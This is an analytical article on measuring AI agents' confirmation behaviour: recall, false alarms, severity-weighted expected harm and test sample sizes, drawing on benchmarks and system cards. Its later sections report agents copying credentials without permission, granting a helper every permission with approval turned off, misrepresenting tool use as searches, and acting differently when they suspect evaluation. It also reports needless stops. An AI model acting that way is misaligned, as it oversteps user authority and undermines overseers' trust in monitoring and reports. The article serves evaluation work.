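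In the main experiment, the models judged an action that someone else had proposed. Pochampally then gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and every model asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because several things changed at once, including the removal of the proposed action and of any mention of permission in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also asked their models outright whether to act or escalate, so those models would probably ask less often in the middle of a task than the thresholds in the first table suggest.

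### Do models ask more when more is at stake?

Pochampally tested whether models respond to the stakes, using 12 pairs of scenarios written to differ only in how serious a mistake would be. Higher stakes reduced how often the models acted by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the students more than any other model, did not change its behaviour on any of the 12 pairs. Making the action irreversible had a more consistent effect, with reductions of 16.7 to 63.3 points.

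The sizes of these effects are unreliable. A later review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those pairs, the effect of stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 41.7 points to 12.0, while for Claude Opus 4.8 it rose to 100. The remaining pairs are few, but they suggest that stakes affect some models much more than others.

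*AgentAbstain* includes high-stakes requests, such as an order for ten times the usual quantity, each paired with an ordinary version. Counting only pairs in which the model completed the ordinary version, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped at the high-stakes version 77.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 10.0%. Each figure comes from about 30 pairs at most. Across the whole benchmark, the models declined or raised a problem about as often when a task would change something (63.0% of responses) as when it only called for a report (62.0%).

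A more abstract experiment suggests one reason. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a tool would be wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They scored each action from −3 to +3 by how far it moved the room towards or away from normal. The models said yes more often to helpful actions than to harmful ones, but no model reliably said yes more often at +3 than at +1. If models are similarly insensitive to the size of possible losses, they may recognise that an action is risky without distinguishing a $20 risk from a $200,000 one. This is only a hypothesis about agents, because the experiment used yes-or-no questions about household objects and similar things.

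### The same model on different tests

All of these studies found large differences between models. But the same model is often clearly more cautious on some tests than on others, which suggests that its threshold is not fixed.

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) found almost the opposite of *DelegationBench*. It gave models 106 workplace scenarios, many based on public incidents, and asked whether an agent should proceed or hold for review. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models allowed 1.0% of the actions they should have held for review, and held 28.1% of those they should have allowed. Three models appear in both studies. Ranges in the table cover two reasoning settings.

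| Model | Misses, *DelegationBench* | Misses, *SteerBench-Work* | False alarms, *DelegationBench* | False alarms, *SteerBench-Work* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 2% | 20.9% | 20–24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 0% | 23.5% | 39–41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 0% | 25.8% | 21–23% |

For Claude Opus 4.8, *d*′ is about 1.1 on the first test and 2.8 on the second, and the criterion falls from about 0.3 to about −0.6. The model therefore found the dangerous actions in *SteerBench-Work* easier to recognise and was also more inclined to hold. The scenarios and the prompt could plausibly explain these differences. In one scenario, a legal review had already found the proposed action unlawful, which leaves little doubt. The prompt also listed the kinds of risk that justify asking, such as destructive or costly actions. Pochampally found that three models followed explicit rules with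 at least 97% accuracy, so a list like this could prevent many misses.

The false alarms in *SteerBench-Work* came mostly from actions that looked risky but had documented clearance. In one case, a credit limit increase had passed signed fairness checks, but all 30 combinations still held it. Serdar and Mertayak wrote the labels themselves, and they acknowledge that the actions to allow may have been harder to judge than the actions to hold. They also weight severity mildly, counting a hard-to-reverse miss only four times as much as an easily reversed one. The study recorded just 15 misses in 1,500 chances, so it provides little evidence about severe misses.

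A model's caution can also change with the kind of work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured several necessary details in each of 300 programming tasks and gave four models a tool for asking about them. On database queries, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61.2% of these gaps, and 54.3% of its questions were relevant. On general software tasks, these figures fell to 34.6% and 26.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also found fewer gaps on software tasks, but the share of its questions that were relevant rose from 35.6% to 47.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about few gaps on either kind of task (14.0% and 23.5%). These tasks test whether an agent notices missing information, so they don't show how it would treat a dangerous action with clear instructions.

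Developers can shift the threshold through instructions, but an instruction that helps one model can make another tiresome to use. *AgentAbstain* tested a strict addition to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which told agents not to proceed if a request was ambiguous or contradictory. Gemini 3 Flash then correctly stopped on 75.1% of the tasks where it should have, up from 44.0%, while its needless stops rose from 5.4% to 11.5%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same text raised correct stops from 79.0% to 92.9% but more than doubled needless ones, from 18.8% to 40.7%. Its *d*′ barely changed, so the prompt mainly moved its threshold.

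A model's miss rate also depends on what counts as escalation. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B missed 32% of required escalations. But it asked for clarification in 29% of the cases that required escalation, so if those questions count, it missed only about 3%. They should count if the person answering could make the clinical decision.

Dong and colleagues call the criterion a setting of each model because it stayed fairly stable when they reworded their questions. Yet it did not consistently predict how the same models behaved on other benchmarks. When the researchers reversed the question, most of the apparent caution in three Qwen3.5 models and one other turned out to be a preference for the word "no". DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju always used 0 for acting and 1 for escalating, so a preference for one digit could have affected the thresholds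 they measured in the same way.

A developer should therefore measure the threshold with the prompt, tools and kind of work the agent will have, and measure it again after a model update. Dong and colleagues tested two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, both the same size. One strongly tended to reject actions, and the other tended to approve them.

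## Why a single confirmation rate hides severe misses

OpenAI publishes its agents' confirmation recall, which is how often an agent asks first when policy requires it to. Recall counts every miss equally, however harmful. Suppose three versions of the office agent each encounter the same 1,000 actions that the user would stop: 900 minor, 95 serious and five severe.

| Version | Minor misses | Serious misses | Severe misses | Recall | Loss |
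|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 95% | $1,000 |
| B | 46 | 0 | 4 | 95% | $800,920 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90% | $2,000 |

Versions A and B have the same recall, but B loses about 800 times as much money as A. B also has higher recall than C, although it loses 400 times as much money as C. A developer who chose by recall alone could pick B as easily as A, and would reject C, which is nearly as safe as A.

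Overall recall is an average of the recall at each severity, weighted by the number of cases:

recall = 0.900 × minor recall + 0.095 × serious recall + 0.005 × severe recall.

The severe cases therefore account for only half a percentage point of recall but $1,000,000 of the $1,113,000 at risk, or 90%. Version B asks about only one of the five severe cases, but matches A's recall by catching four more minor ones. At 95% recall, the loss could range from $1,000, if all 50 misses are minor, to $1,045,000, if they include all five severe cases and 45 serious ones. Even an agent with 99.5% recall could lose $1,000,000, because its five misses could be the five severe cases.

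Real agents could resemble either A or B. A developer can train an agent to be especially careful with payments, so that most of its misses are minor. But severe cases are rare and often unusual, so an agent may handle them worse than everyday ones. Pochampally also found that some models ask barely more often when the stakes rise.

### OpenAI's confirmation scores

In January 2025, OpenAI reported an average confirmation recall of 92% for Operator across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. If the average weighted every task equally, Operator failed to ask for confirmation on about 49 of them. The average category had about 30 tasks, so Operator could have failed on every task in one category and still scored 92%.

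Four months later, OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model, and recall on the same test rose from 92% to 94%. OpenAI (2025) added that Operator "now" asked before every financial transaction in the test, which suggests that the first version had missed some, though nobody could have known this from the 92% figure.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports an overall recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, with separate figures for critical actions. The agent asked 100.0% of the time before completing a financial transaction or editing document permissions, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the later GPT-5.6 card also separate financial transactions and high-stakes messages from "general confirmation". The table gives the scores from these two cards as percentages, on the assumption that they also measure recall.

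| Model | Overall or general | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | 92% | – | – |
| Operator on o3 (May 2025) | 94% | 100% | – |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 93% | 98% | 99% |
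| GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) | 93% | 100% | 99% |

ChatGPT agent has the lowest overall recall of the three 2025 agents but almost perfect recall on critical actions, so it resembles version C. Among the GPT-5.6 models, general recall is a poor guide to recall on financial transactions. Terra has the best general recall of the three but ties for the lowest on financial transactions, while Luna has slightly lower general recall but never missed a transaction.

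General recall fell by one percentage point between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and recall on financial transactions fell by two. When recall is close to 100%, the change in miss rates is more informative. The general miss rate rose from about 6% to 7%, while the miss rate on financial transactions at least tripled, from less than 0.5% (which rounds to zero) to about 2%.

OpenAI gives no case counts for these scores, so this increase could be due to chance. Suppose the test had 100 financial transactions, and GPT-5.5 missed none while Sol missed two. If two equally good models made two misses between them, both misses would fall on the same model about half the time. To meet the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, Sol would need at least six misses to GPT-5.5's none. At a 2% miss rate, six misses would take about 300 transactions.

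Changes in the test also make small differences hard to interpret. When OpenAI published results for ChatGPT agent, it listed the two versions of Operator at 90.8% and 92.1%, down from the 92% and 94% first reported. Both drops are larger than the one-point fall in general recall from GPT-5.5 to Sol. OpenAI also considers ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate, because a large share of the recorded failures were "false negatives", presumably cases where the agent asked but the grader didn't recognise it.

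Overall recall also depends on the mix of cases. If an agent asks about 90% of ordinary risky actions and 99% of critical ones, its recall is 90.9% on a test where one action in ten is critical, and 94.5% on a test where half are. A developer could raise the score by several points just by adding critical actions such as payments to the test. The early scores are best read as a record of what OpenAI measured at the time, and comparisons are safest within one card's table.

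### Did confirmations cut Operator's risk by 90%?

Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI found 13 errors in 100 everyday prompts, five of them to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. It said confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by approximately 90%. A 90% reduction would leave about one irreversible or possibly severe error in 200 tasks. Since this estimate is based on only five errors, the true figure could be from about one in 600 to one in 90, even if the 90% is exactly right.

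The 90% is close to Operator's 92% recall, but recall equals the reduction in risk only under certain conditions. If *r* is again the catch rate, then

share of harm prevented = *r* × (potential loss from errors the agent asks about) / (potential loss from all errors).

This equals recall only if users catch every error they see (*r* = 1) and the errors the agent asks about are as costly on average as the ones it misses. With a perfect reviewer, version A prevents 99.9% of the potential loss and version B only 28%, although both have 95% recall. If users caught half of the errors, version A would prevent only about 50%. Users of Claude Code approve more than nine in ten permission prompts. That rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch, but it is reason enough not to assume they catch them all.

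Operator's recall covers all the actions on which it should have asked, including those it was about to carry out correctly. The reduction in risk, however, depends on how often it asks when it is about to make a mistake. Suppose 5% of these actions are mistakes, and the agent asks before 93.7% of the correct actions but only 60% of the mistaken ones. Its recall is still 92%, but users get no chance to stop 40% of the mistakes. This could easily happen, because one misunderstanding can cause both the mistake and the failure to ask. For example, an agent that mistakes a "send" button for "save draft" has no reason to ask before pressing it.

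Operator's errors show that whether a user catches a mistake depends on what the confirmation question says. A user would probably notice the wrong food item in an order summary. The medication reminder with the wrong date is harder to catch, because the question has to include the date and the user has to remember the right one. In the two cases where Operator removed email labels in bulk, a question such as "Should I remove these labels?" might have sounded exactly like what the user had requested.

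Counting harmful outcomes with and without a confirmation policy measures the effect more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for simulated workplace tasks involving email, messaging, web browsing and sales. The table shows the rates of several unintended outcomes for Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
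|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy reduced Sol's unintended outcomes by 57% overall, with reductions of 81% for unauthorised transactions, 38% for data leaks and 35% for messages to outsiders. Astra caused far fewer problems to begin with, and the policy reduced them by 12% overall but didn't reduce data leaks at all. A company mainly worried about leaks would substantially overestimate the policy's benefit if it relied on Sol's overall figure.

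These results show that the benefit of confirmations can vary greatly between kinds of harm, and that high recall guarantees little in harder conditions. Sol scored 98% for financial transactions in the confirmation test, yet its rate of unauthorised transactions in the workplace test was 7.4%, even with the policy in place. The results don't refute the 90% claim for Operator, because OpenAI deliberately made the workplace tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files or accounts, and a model may ask some questions even without a policy.

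The table still counts a $5 purchase and a $50,000 one equally. Sorting outcomes by type helps a company see which harms to expect, but measuring the total harm would require weighting each outcome by its severity.

### Recall without a false-alarm rate

OpenAI doesn't report a false-alarm rate with any of its confirmation scores for these models, so even a perfect score could just mean that a model asks a lot. A model with 94% recall has an excellent *d*′ of 3.9 if its false-alarm rate is 1%, but only 2.1 if that rate is 30%.

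This matters for comparing models because their readiness to ask changes between releases. In its developer guide, OpenAI describes Astra as more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, and warns that it may stop when the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. A rise in recall could come from such a change.

OpenAI reports both kinds of error for refusals, where a model declines a harmful request. The o3 version of Operator refused every test request involving illicit activities or prohibited purchases, up from 97% for the first version, while its rate of needless refusals fell from 30% to 13%. Since both error rates fell, the newer model must have been better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the same document, OpenAI reports that confirmation recall rose from 92% to 94% but gives no count of needless questions, so readers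 can't tell whether the newer model also got better at judging when to ask.

A developer can also pair a safety score with a measure of completed work. OpenAI tests whether coding agents avoid overwriting a user's changes. Sol avoided this 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. An agent that did nothing would score 100%, so OpenAI also reports how often a model both preserves the user's changes and finishes the task correctly. Both models did so 44% of the time.

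The most complete example is OpenAI's test of auto-review, in which a second model checks some of an agent's actions before they run. OpenAI wrote 30 disallowed actions for each of six categories, such as destructive actions and financial commitments, and measured the reviewer's recall on them. It then ran the reviewer on 5,000 unedited requests from employees' work and measured how many it denied. Some of those denials may have been correct, so the denial rate may overstate the false alarms, but it would show if the reviewer simply blocked everything. In the results by category, recall was somewhat lower when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action, which an overall rate would have made harder to see.

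### How many severe cases a test needs

Reporting severe cases separately creates a new problem, because there are so few of them. Suppose an agent misses a share *m* of severe cases. The chance that it misses none of *n* independent test cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test leaves plausible:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

This approximation, the rule of three, works well when *n* is above about 30. The table gives exact values for several tests in which the agent made no errors. Some of these tests involve dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on Astra.

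| Test with no errors | Cases | The true error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| The office agent asks about all its severe cases | 5 | 45% |
| ChatGPT agent does not share sensitive data by mistake | 8 | 31% |
| Dots respect an explicit change in permissions | 17 | 16% |
| Dots are not misled by false hints in notifications | 151 | 2.0% |
| A hypothetical test of severe cases | 3,000 | 0.1% |

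Version A's perfect record on severe cases is therefore weak evidence, since an agent that missed 45% of them would have a 5% chance of the same result. Operator's baseline test has the same limitation. OpenAI's example of a severe mistake is transferring a large sum to the wrong party. None of the test's 13 errors was of this kind, but 100 prompts are too few to rule out a rate of such errors as high as 3%.

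In 100,000 actions, the office agent meets five severe cases, and missing one costs $200,000. At a miss rate of 0.1%, these misses cost $1,000 on average, as much as all of version A's minor misses. At 1%, they cost $10,000. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 severe cases without a miss, or about 4,750 with one miss. The office agent would need to take 60 million actions to meet 3,000 severe cases, so in practice the developer has to write them as test cases.

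Written test cases are seldom independent. If 3,000 cases are variations on 20 situations, an agent may pass or fail all 150 variations of a situation, depending on whether it understands that situation. If this happens for every situation, the test is only as informative as one with 20 cases, and a perfect score is still compatible with a miss rate of 14%.

OpenAI warns that the confidence intervals for its tests of dangerous capabilities can be too narrow when a pass rate is near 0% or 100%. It calculates them by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, which doesn't capture all of the variation between problems. If a test contains no misses, resampling can never produce one, so this method would give a miss rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

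Tests that do contain misses can be nearly as uncertain. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for the full auto mode pipeline corresponds to about nine misses in 52 real overeager actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Splitting the 52 cases by severity would make the interval for each level even wider.

The grader's errors also matter more as the miss rate falls. At a true miss rate of 0.1%, a test with 3,000 severe cases contains about three misses. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of the cases where the agent correctly asked as misses, it adds about 30 false ones. Someone therefore has to read every apparent miss, which is practical when there are only a few dozen. OpenAI did this in two tests of Astra's behaviour over long tasks, and in each it found that the only flagged attempt to break the rules was a false positive.

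A small test is still worth running because it can expose a very bad agent, even though it can't prove that an agent is good. Version B, which misses 80% of severe cases, has about a one in 3,000 chance of getting five out of five right. An agent that misses half of severe cases has a 99.9% chance of missing at least one in a test of ten.

A developer with enough ordinary traffic can also count severe incidents without building a test set. OpenAI simulated Sol and Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitor to grade their behaviour. The monitor raised 34 flags at severity level 3 or above for Astra and 73 for Sol. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.04% to 0.09% of tasks for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

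But the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's, because it relied on the models' chain of thought. OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. These counts also don't measure recall, because they don't show how many severe actions each model considered and asked about first.

For some actions, a developer can avoid a large test by always requiring the user's approval, so the model doesn't decide whether to ask. The Insider's *OpenAI запустила ChatGPT Wallet* describes a payment service for OpenAI's agents in which the user reviews the items, total and card before every purchase, then approves it with a face scan or fingerprint. The payment system issues the temporary card details needed to pay only after that approval. An agent using the wallet can't skip this step even if it misjudges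 the risk, although the user can still approve the wrong purchase.

### When an overall rate is useful

Developers can reasonably keep a single overall rate because it can show whether an update has made an agent worse. It pools all the cases, so it is more precise than the rate for any one category. On Operator's 607 tasks, a recall of 92% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, while the same recall on a category of 30 tasks would have a margin of about ten. If a new system prompt made the agent stop asking before most kinds of action, the overall rate would quickly show the drop.

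This works only if the developer runs the old and new versions on the same cases, with the same policy and grader, and also checks the false-alarm rate. Otherwise, the developer could mistake a change in the test for a change in the agent, or think an agent has improved when it has only started asking about everything. If the two versions' results are independent, a fall of less than about three points on 607 tasks could easily be chance. By that standard, Operator's rise from 92% to 94% is not clear evidence of progress. Comparing the two versions task by task can detect smaller changes because it removes variation in task difficulty.

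The overall rate can show how well an agent handles severe cases only if both tend to get worse together. This is plausible if an update raises the agent's threshold for asking before every kind of action, but not if it affects one kind more than others. If three of the 607 tasks were severe, an agent that stopped asking on all three would lose only about half a percentage point of overall recall, too little to notice.

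OpenAI's 2025 results include a narrow regression of this kind in a related safeguard. Between the o3 version of Operator and ChatGPT agent, overall confirmation recall fell from 92.1% to 91.0%, while the share of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, that the agent correctly refused fell from 98% to 89%. These failures were not necessarily harmful, because an agent that fails to refuse a transfer may still ask before making it. But the share of these tasks that depended on the agent asking first rose more than fivefold, from 2% to 11%, and anyone tracking only the overall confirmation rate would have missed the increase.

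## Measuring expected harm per task

Even if we know an agent's recall at each level of severity, we can't tell how much damage it does without knowing how often harmful actions come up and what each one costs. Expected harm per task combines these quantities in one average:

expected harm per task = Σ (*h* × *g* × *L*).

For each severity class, *h* is the number of harmful actions the agent is about to take in an average task, *g* is the share of them that gets through, and *L* is the loss from each one that does. Σ means we add up the results for all classes. A harmful action gets through if the agent doesn't ask or the reviewer approves it, so *g* = 1 − recall × catch rate.

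If the office agent never asks, every harmful action gets through and *g* is 1.

| Severity | Harmful actions per task | Loss from each | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.09 | $20 | $1.80 |
| Serious | 0.0095 | $1,000 | $9.50 |
| Severe | 0.0005 | $200,000 | $100.00 |
| Total | 0.1 | | $111.30 |

About 90% of the total comes from five actions in 10,000 tasks.

Questions also have a cost, which is the number asked per task times the cost of each. Here are both costs for three ways of using the office agent, assuming a perfect reviewer.

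| Policy | Expected harm per task | Cost of questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $111.30 | $0 |
| Ask with 95% recall at every severity and a 5% false-alarm rate | $5.57 | $1.18 |
| Always ask | $0 | $20.00 |

Developers should report the cost of questions separately from the expected harm because the two figures differ in reliability. Developers can count questions and time the answers, but they have to estimate harm from rare events and uncertain losses. Separate figures also let readers apply their own price per question. If the reviewer caught only half of the harmful actions they saw, the expected harm in the middle row would rise to $58.43, while the cost of questions would stay the same.

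### How small risks add up over a long task

Suppose each action has a probability *m* of being harmful and getting through, independently of the others. The chance that this happens at least once in a task of *k* actions is

1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ.

With 95% recall and a perfect reviewer, *m* is 0.05% for the office agent, or one action in 2,000. For severe actions alone, it is one in 400,000.

| Actions in the task | Chance that any harmful action gets through | Chance that a severe one gets through |
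|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.025% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 2.5% |

Because each step can add harm, an agent that seems safe on ten-step errands can be quite risky on a job that runs overnight, even if it is just as careful at every step. Two agents' expected harm per task is therefore comparable only if their tasks are of similar length.

The chance of at least one harmful event is easy to confuse with the expected number of events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It gives the result as about 1, which is the expected number of harmful outputs per day. The chance of at least one is about 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

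Expected harm depends on the expected number of harmful actions, which can be calculated without assuming that errors are independent. In a task of 1,000 actions, the office agent lets through 0.5 harmful actions on average. The chance that a task contains any harm is 39% if errors are independent, but about 10% if one misunderstanding typically causes five harmful actions in a row. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the expected harm is the same.

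### Estimating how often harm occurs

Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate how often it will take harmful actions by replaying real work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next response, and used a grading model to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same grading model to real traffic and compared the rates.

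Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. If the office agent's real rate of severe actions were also 21 times the forecast, a forecast cost of $100 per task would really be about $2,100.

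Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and records of past tool responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have these aids, the judge picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

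The method regenerates only one turn, so it can miss harm that develops over several exchanges with the user. It also can't measure very rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

After a release, a developer can grade real sessions instead. This measures *h* × *g* directly, since the sessions show how much harm got through with real users and reviewers. But a grader may overlook damage that appears only after the session ends, and severe harm is so rare that a developer usually needs written test cases as well.

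### Weighting test cases back to real frequencies

Written test cases can show how often an agent misses each kind of harmful action, but the proportion of each kind in the test is artificial. Suppose a developer tests the office agent on 100 harmful actions of each severity, and it misses 10 minor, 5 serious and 2 severe ones. To estimate the expected harm in real use, the developer weights each case by its severity class's share of real harmful actions, divided by that class's share of the harmful actions in the test.

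| Severity | Share of real harmful actions | Share of test | Weight | Loss from misses in the test | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90% | 33.3% | 2.7 | $200 | $540 |
| Serious | 9.5% | 33.3% | 0.285 | $5,000 | $1,425 |
| Severe | 0.5% | 33.3% | 0.015 | $400,000 | $6,000 |

The weighted loss is $7,965 for 300 cases, or $26.55 per harmful action. With 0.1 harmful actions per task, the expected harm is about $2.66 per task. Without the weights, the same calculation gives about $135, which is more than the $111.30 for an agent that never asks.

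*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, uses weights of this kind. Half of its sample came from a site that supplied 64.4% of the packages, so each package from that site received a weight of 0.644/0.5, or 1.29. If a developer samples cases with very unequal probabilities, dividing by the sum of the weights is safer than dividing by the number of cases. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does this to stabilize its estimates of failure rates.

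Weighting corrects the mix of cases but doesn't add information about rare ones. Two severe misses account for $2.00 of the $2.66. The 95% confidence interval for two misses in 100 is about 0.2% to 7%, so the true severe harm could be from about $0.24 to $7 per task. The estimate also depends on the cases within each class resembling real ones.

A developer can use the same idea to choose which real actions to label. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide a classifier's decisions into groups, pick likely errors more often within each group, and then give the overrepresented cases less weight. On a set of handwritten digits with an error rate of about 1%, their estimate from 100 labels had a mean squared error about nine times smaller than one from random sampling. The benefit was much smaller on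 some other datasets, and simpler methods sometimes did better. The method also requires that every possible error have some chance of selection, so it can't account for a type of harm that the sample cannot contain, such as misuse of a tool that the agent didn't have when the developer collected the data.

An agent may also behave differently each time it faces the same case. Angell and colleagues gave five language models 313 harmful requests. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable answer to each. When it generated 10,000 varied answers to each, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. If agents' decisions to ask vary in a similar way, running each severe case once could easily miss a serious weakness.

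To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers sampled from a version of the model they had made less safe. They then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. So far the method has been used for text, and applying it to an agent would also require realistic responses from the agent's tools.

### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

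In flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious unintended harm (level 7 or above) in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that the rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

The comparison suggests that auto mode lets through less severe harm, but it wasn't randomised. Users chose whether to turn auto mode on, and those who did may have differed from other users in skill or kind of work. Some actions could also run without review under manual approval. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

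The preselection of sessions is a more serious problem. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 sessions contain serious unintended harm in each mode, and that the pipeline flags all of them. If it also flags 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode sessions, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions contain harm. The two modes would be equally safe, and the difference would come entirely from false alarms. There is no evidence that this happened, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates that could rule it out.

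These rates are also needed to convert the result into harm per session. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 6.3% of those were harmful, that would be 0.063% of all manual sessions, plus any harmful sessions the pipeline missed. Differences in session length could bias the comparison the other way. Auto mode allows longer uninterrupted work, so if its sessions contained more actions, each had more opportunities for harm, and auto mode's advantage per action would be larger than its advantage per session.

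### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI avoids some of these problems by giving two models the same tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took internal coding sessions that employees had run with GPT-5.5 and an early version of Sol. It had both models redo the final turn with simulated tools, and a monitor graded the severity of the results. Sol took more level 3 actions, which users would strongly object to. In one example from internal use, a job couldn't read its cloud files, so Sol searched for login credentials stored on one machine and copied them to another without permission.

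OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's real internal use, which is good evidence that the simulation predicted at least the direction of the change. The company describes the absolute rates as low and suspects that part of the increase came from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings.

OpenAI used the same method to compare GPT-6 Astra with Sol on 54,218 tasks. It also counted milder flags and signs that the models suspected they were being tested.

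| | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at level 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra therefore had 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above, though flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. The last row calls for caution because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Only 0.76% of the original sessions showed such awareness. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The simulation was also imperfect: a judge model mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one only 42.6% of the time.

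OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites this result among its reasons for calling Astra better aligned than Sol. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from flags on simulated, mundane tasks. The objection is fair for rare catastrophes, because a failure that occurs in one task in a million would have only a 5% chance of appearing even once in 54,218 tasks. But everyday tasks are the right sample for estimating the harm from everyday coding. OpenAI recommends using the results mainly as a signal about internal risk, because outside users' work differs from its employees'.

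The flag counts don't include the size of each loss. If level 3 flags cost $1,000 each on average, the expected harm would be $1.35 per task for Sol and $0.63 for Astra. But one expensive mistake among Astra's 34 could cause a larger loss than all 73 of Sol's combined. Some losses also depend on later events. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission across its connected services and turned off approval for individual actions. This did no immediate damage, so any loss depends on what the helper does later.

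### When the losses are guesses

The $200,000 loss for a severe miss in the office agent example is invented, yet it determines about 90% of the expected harm. A real developer's estimate may not be much better, because few organisations have had enough severe incidents to calculate an average. Sceptics could reasonably object that the result is a guess and shouldn't be called a measurement.

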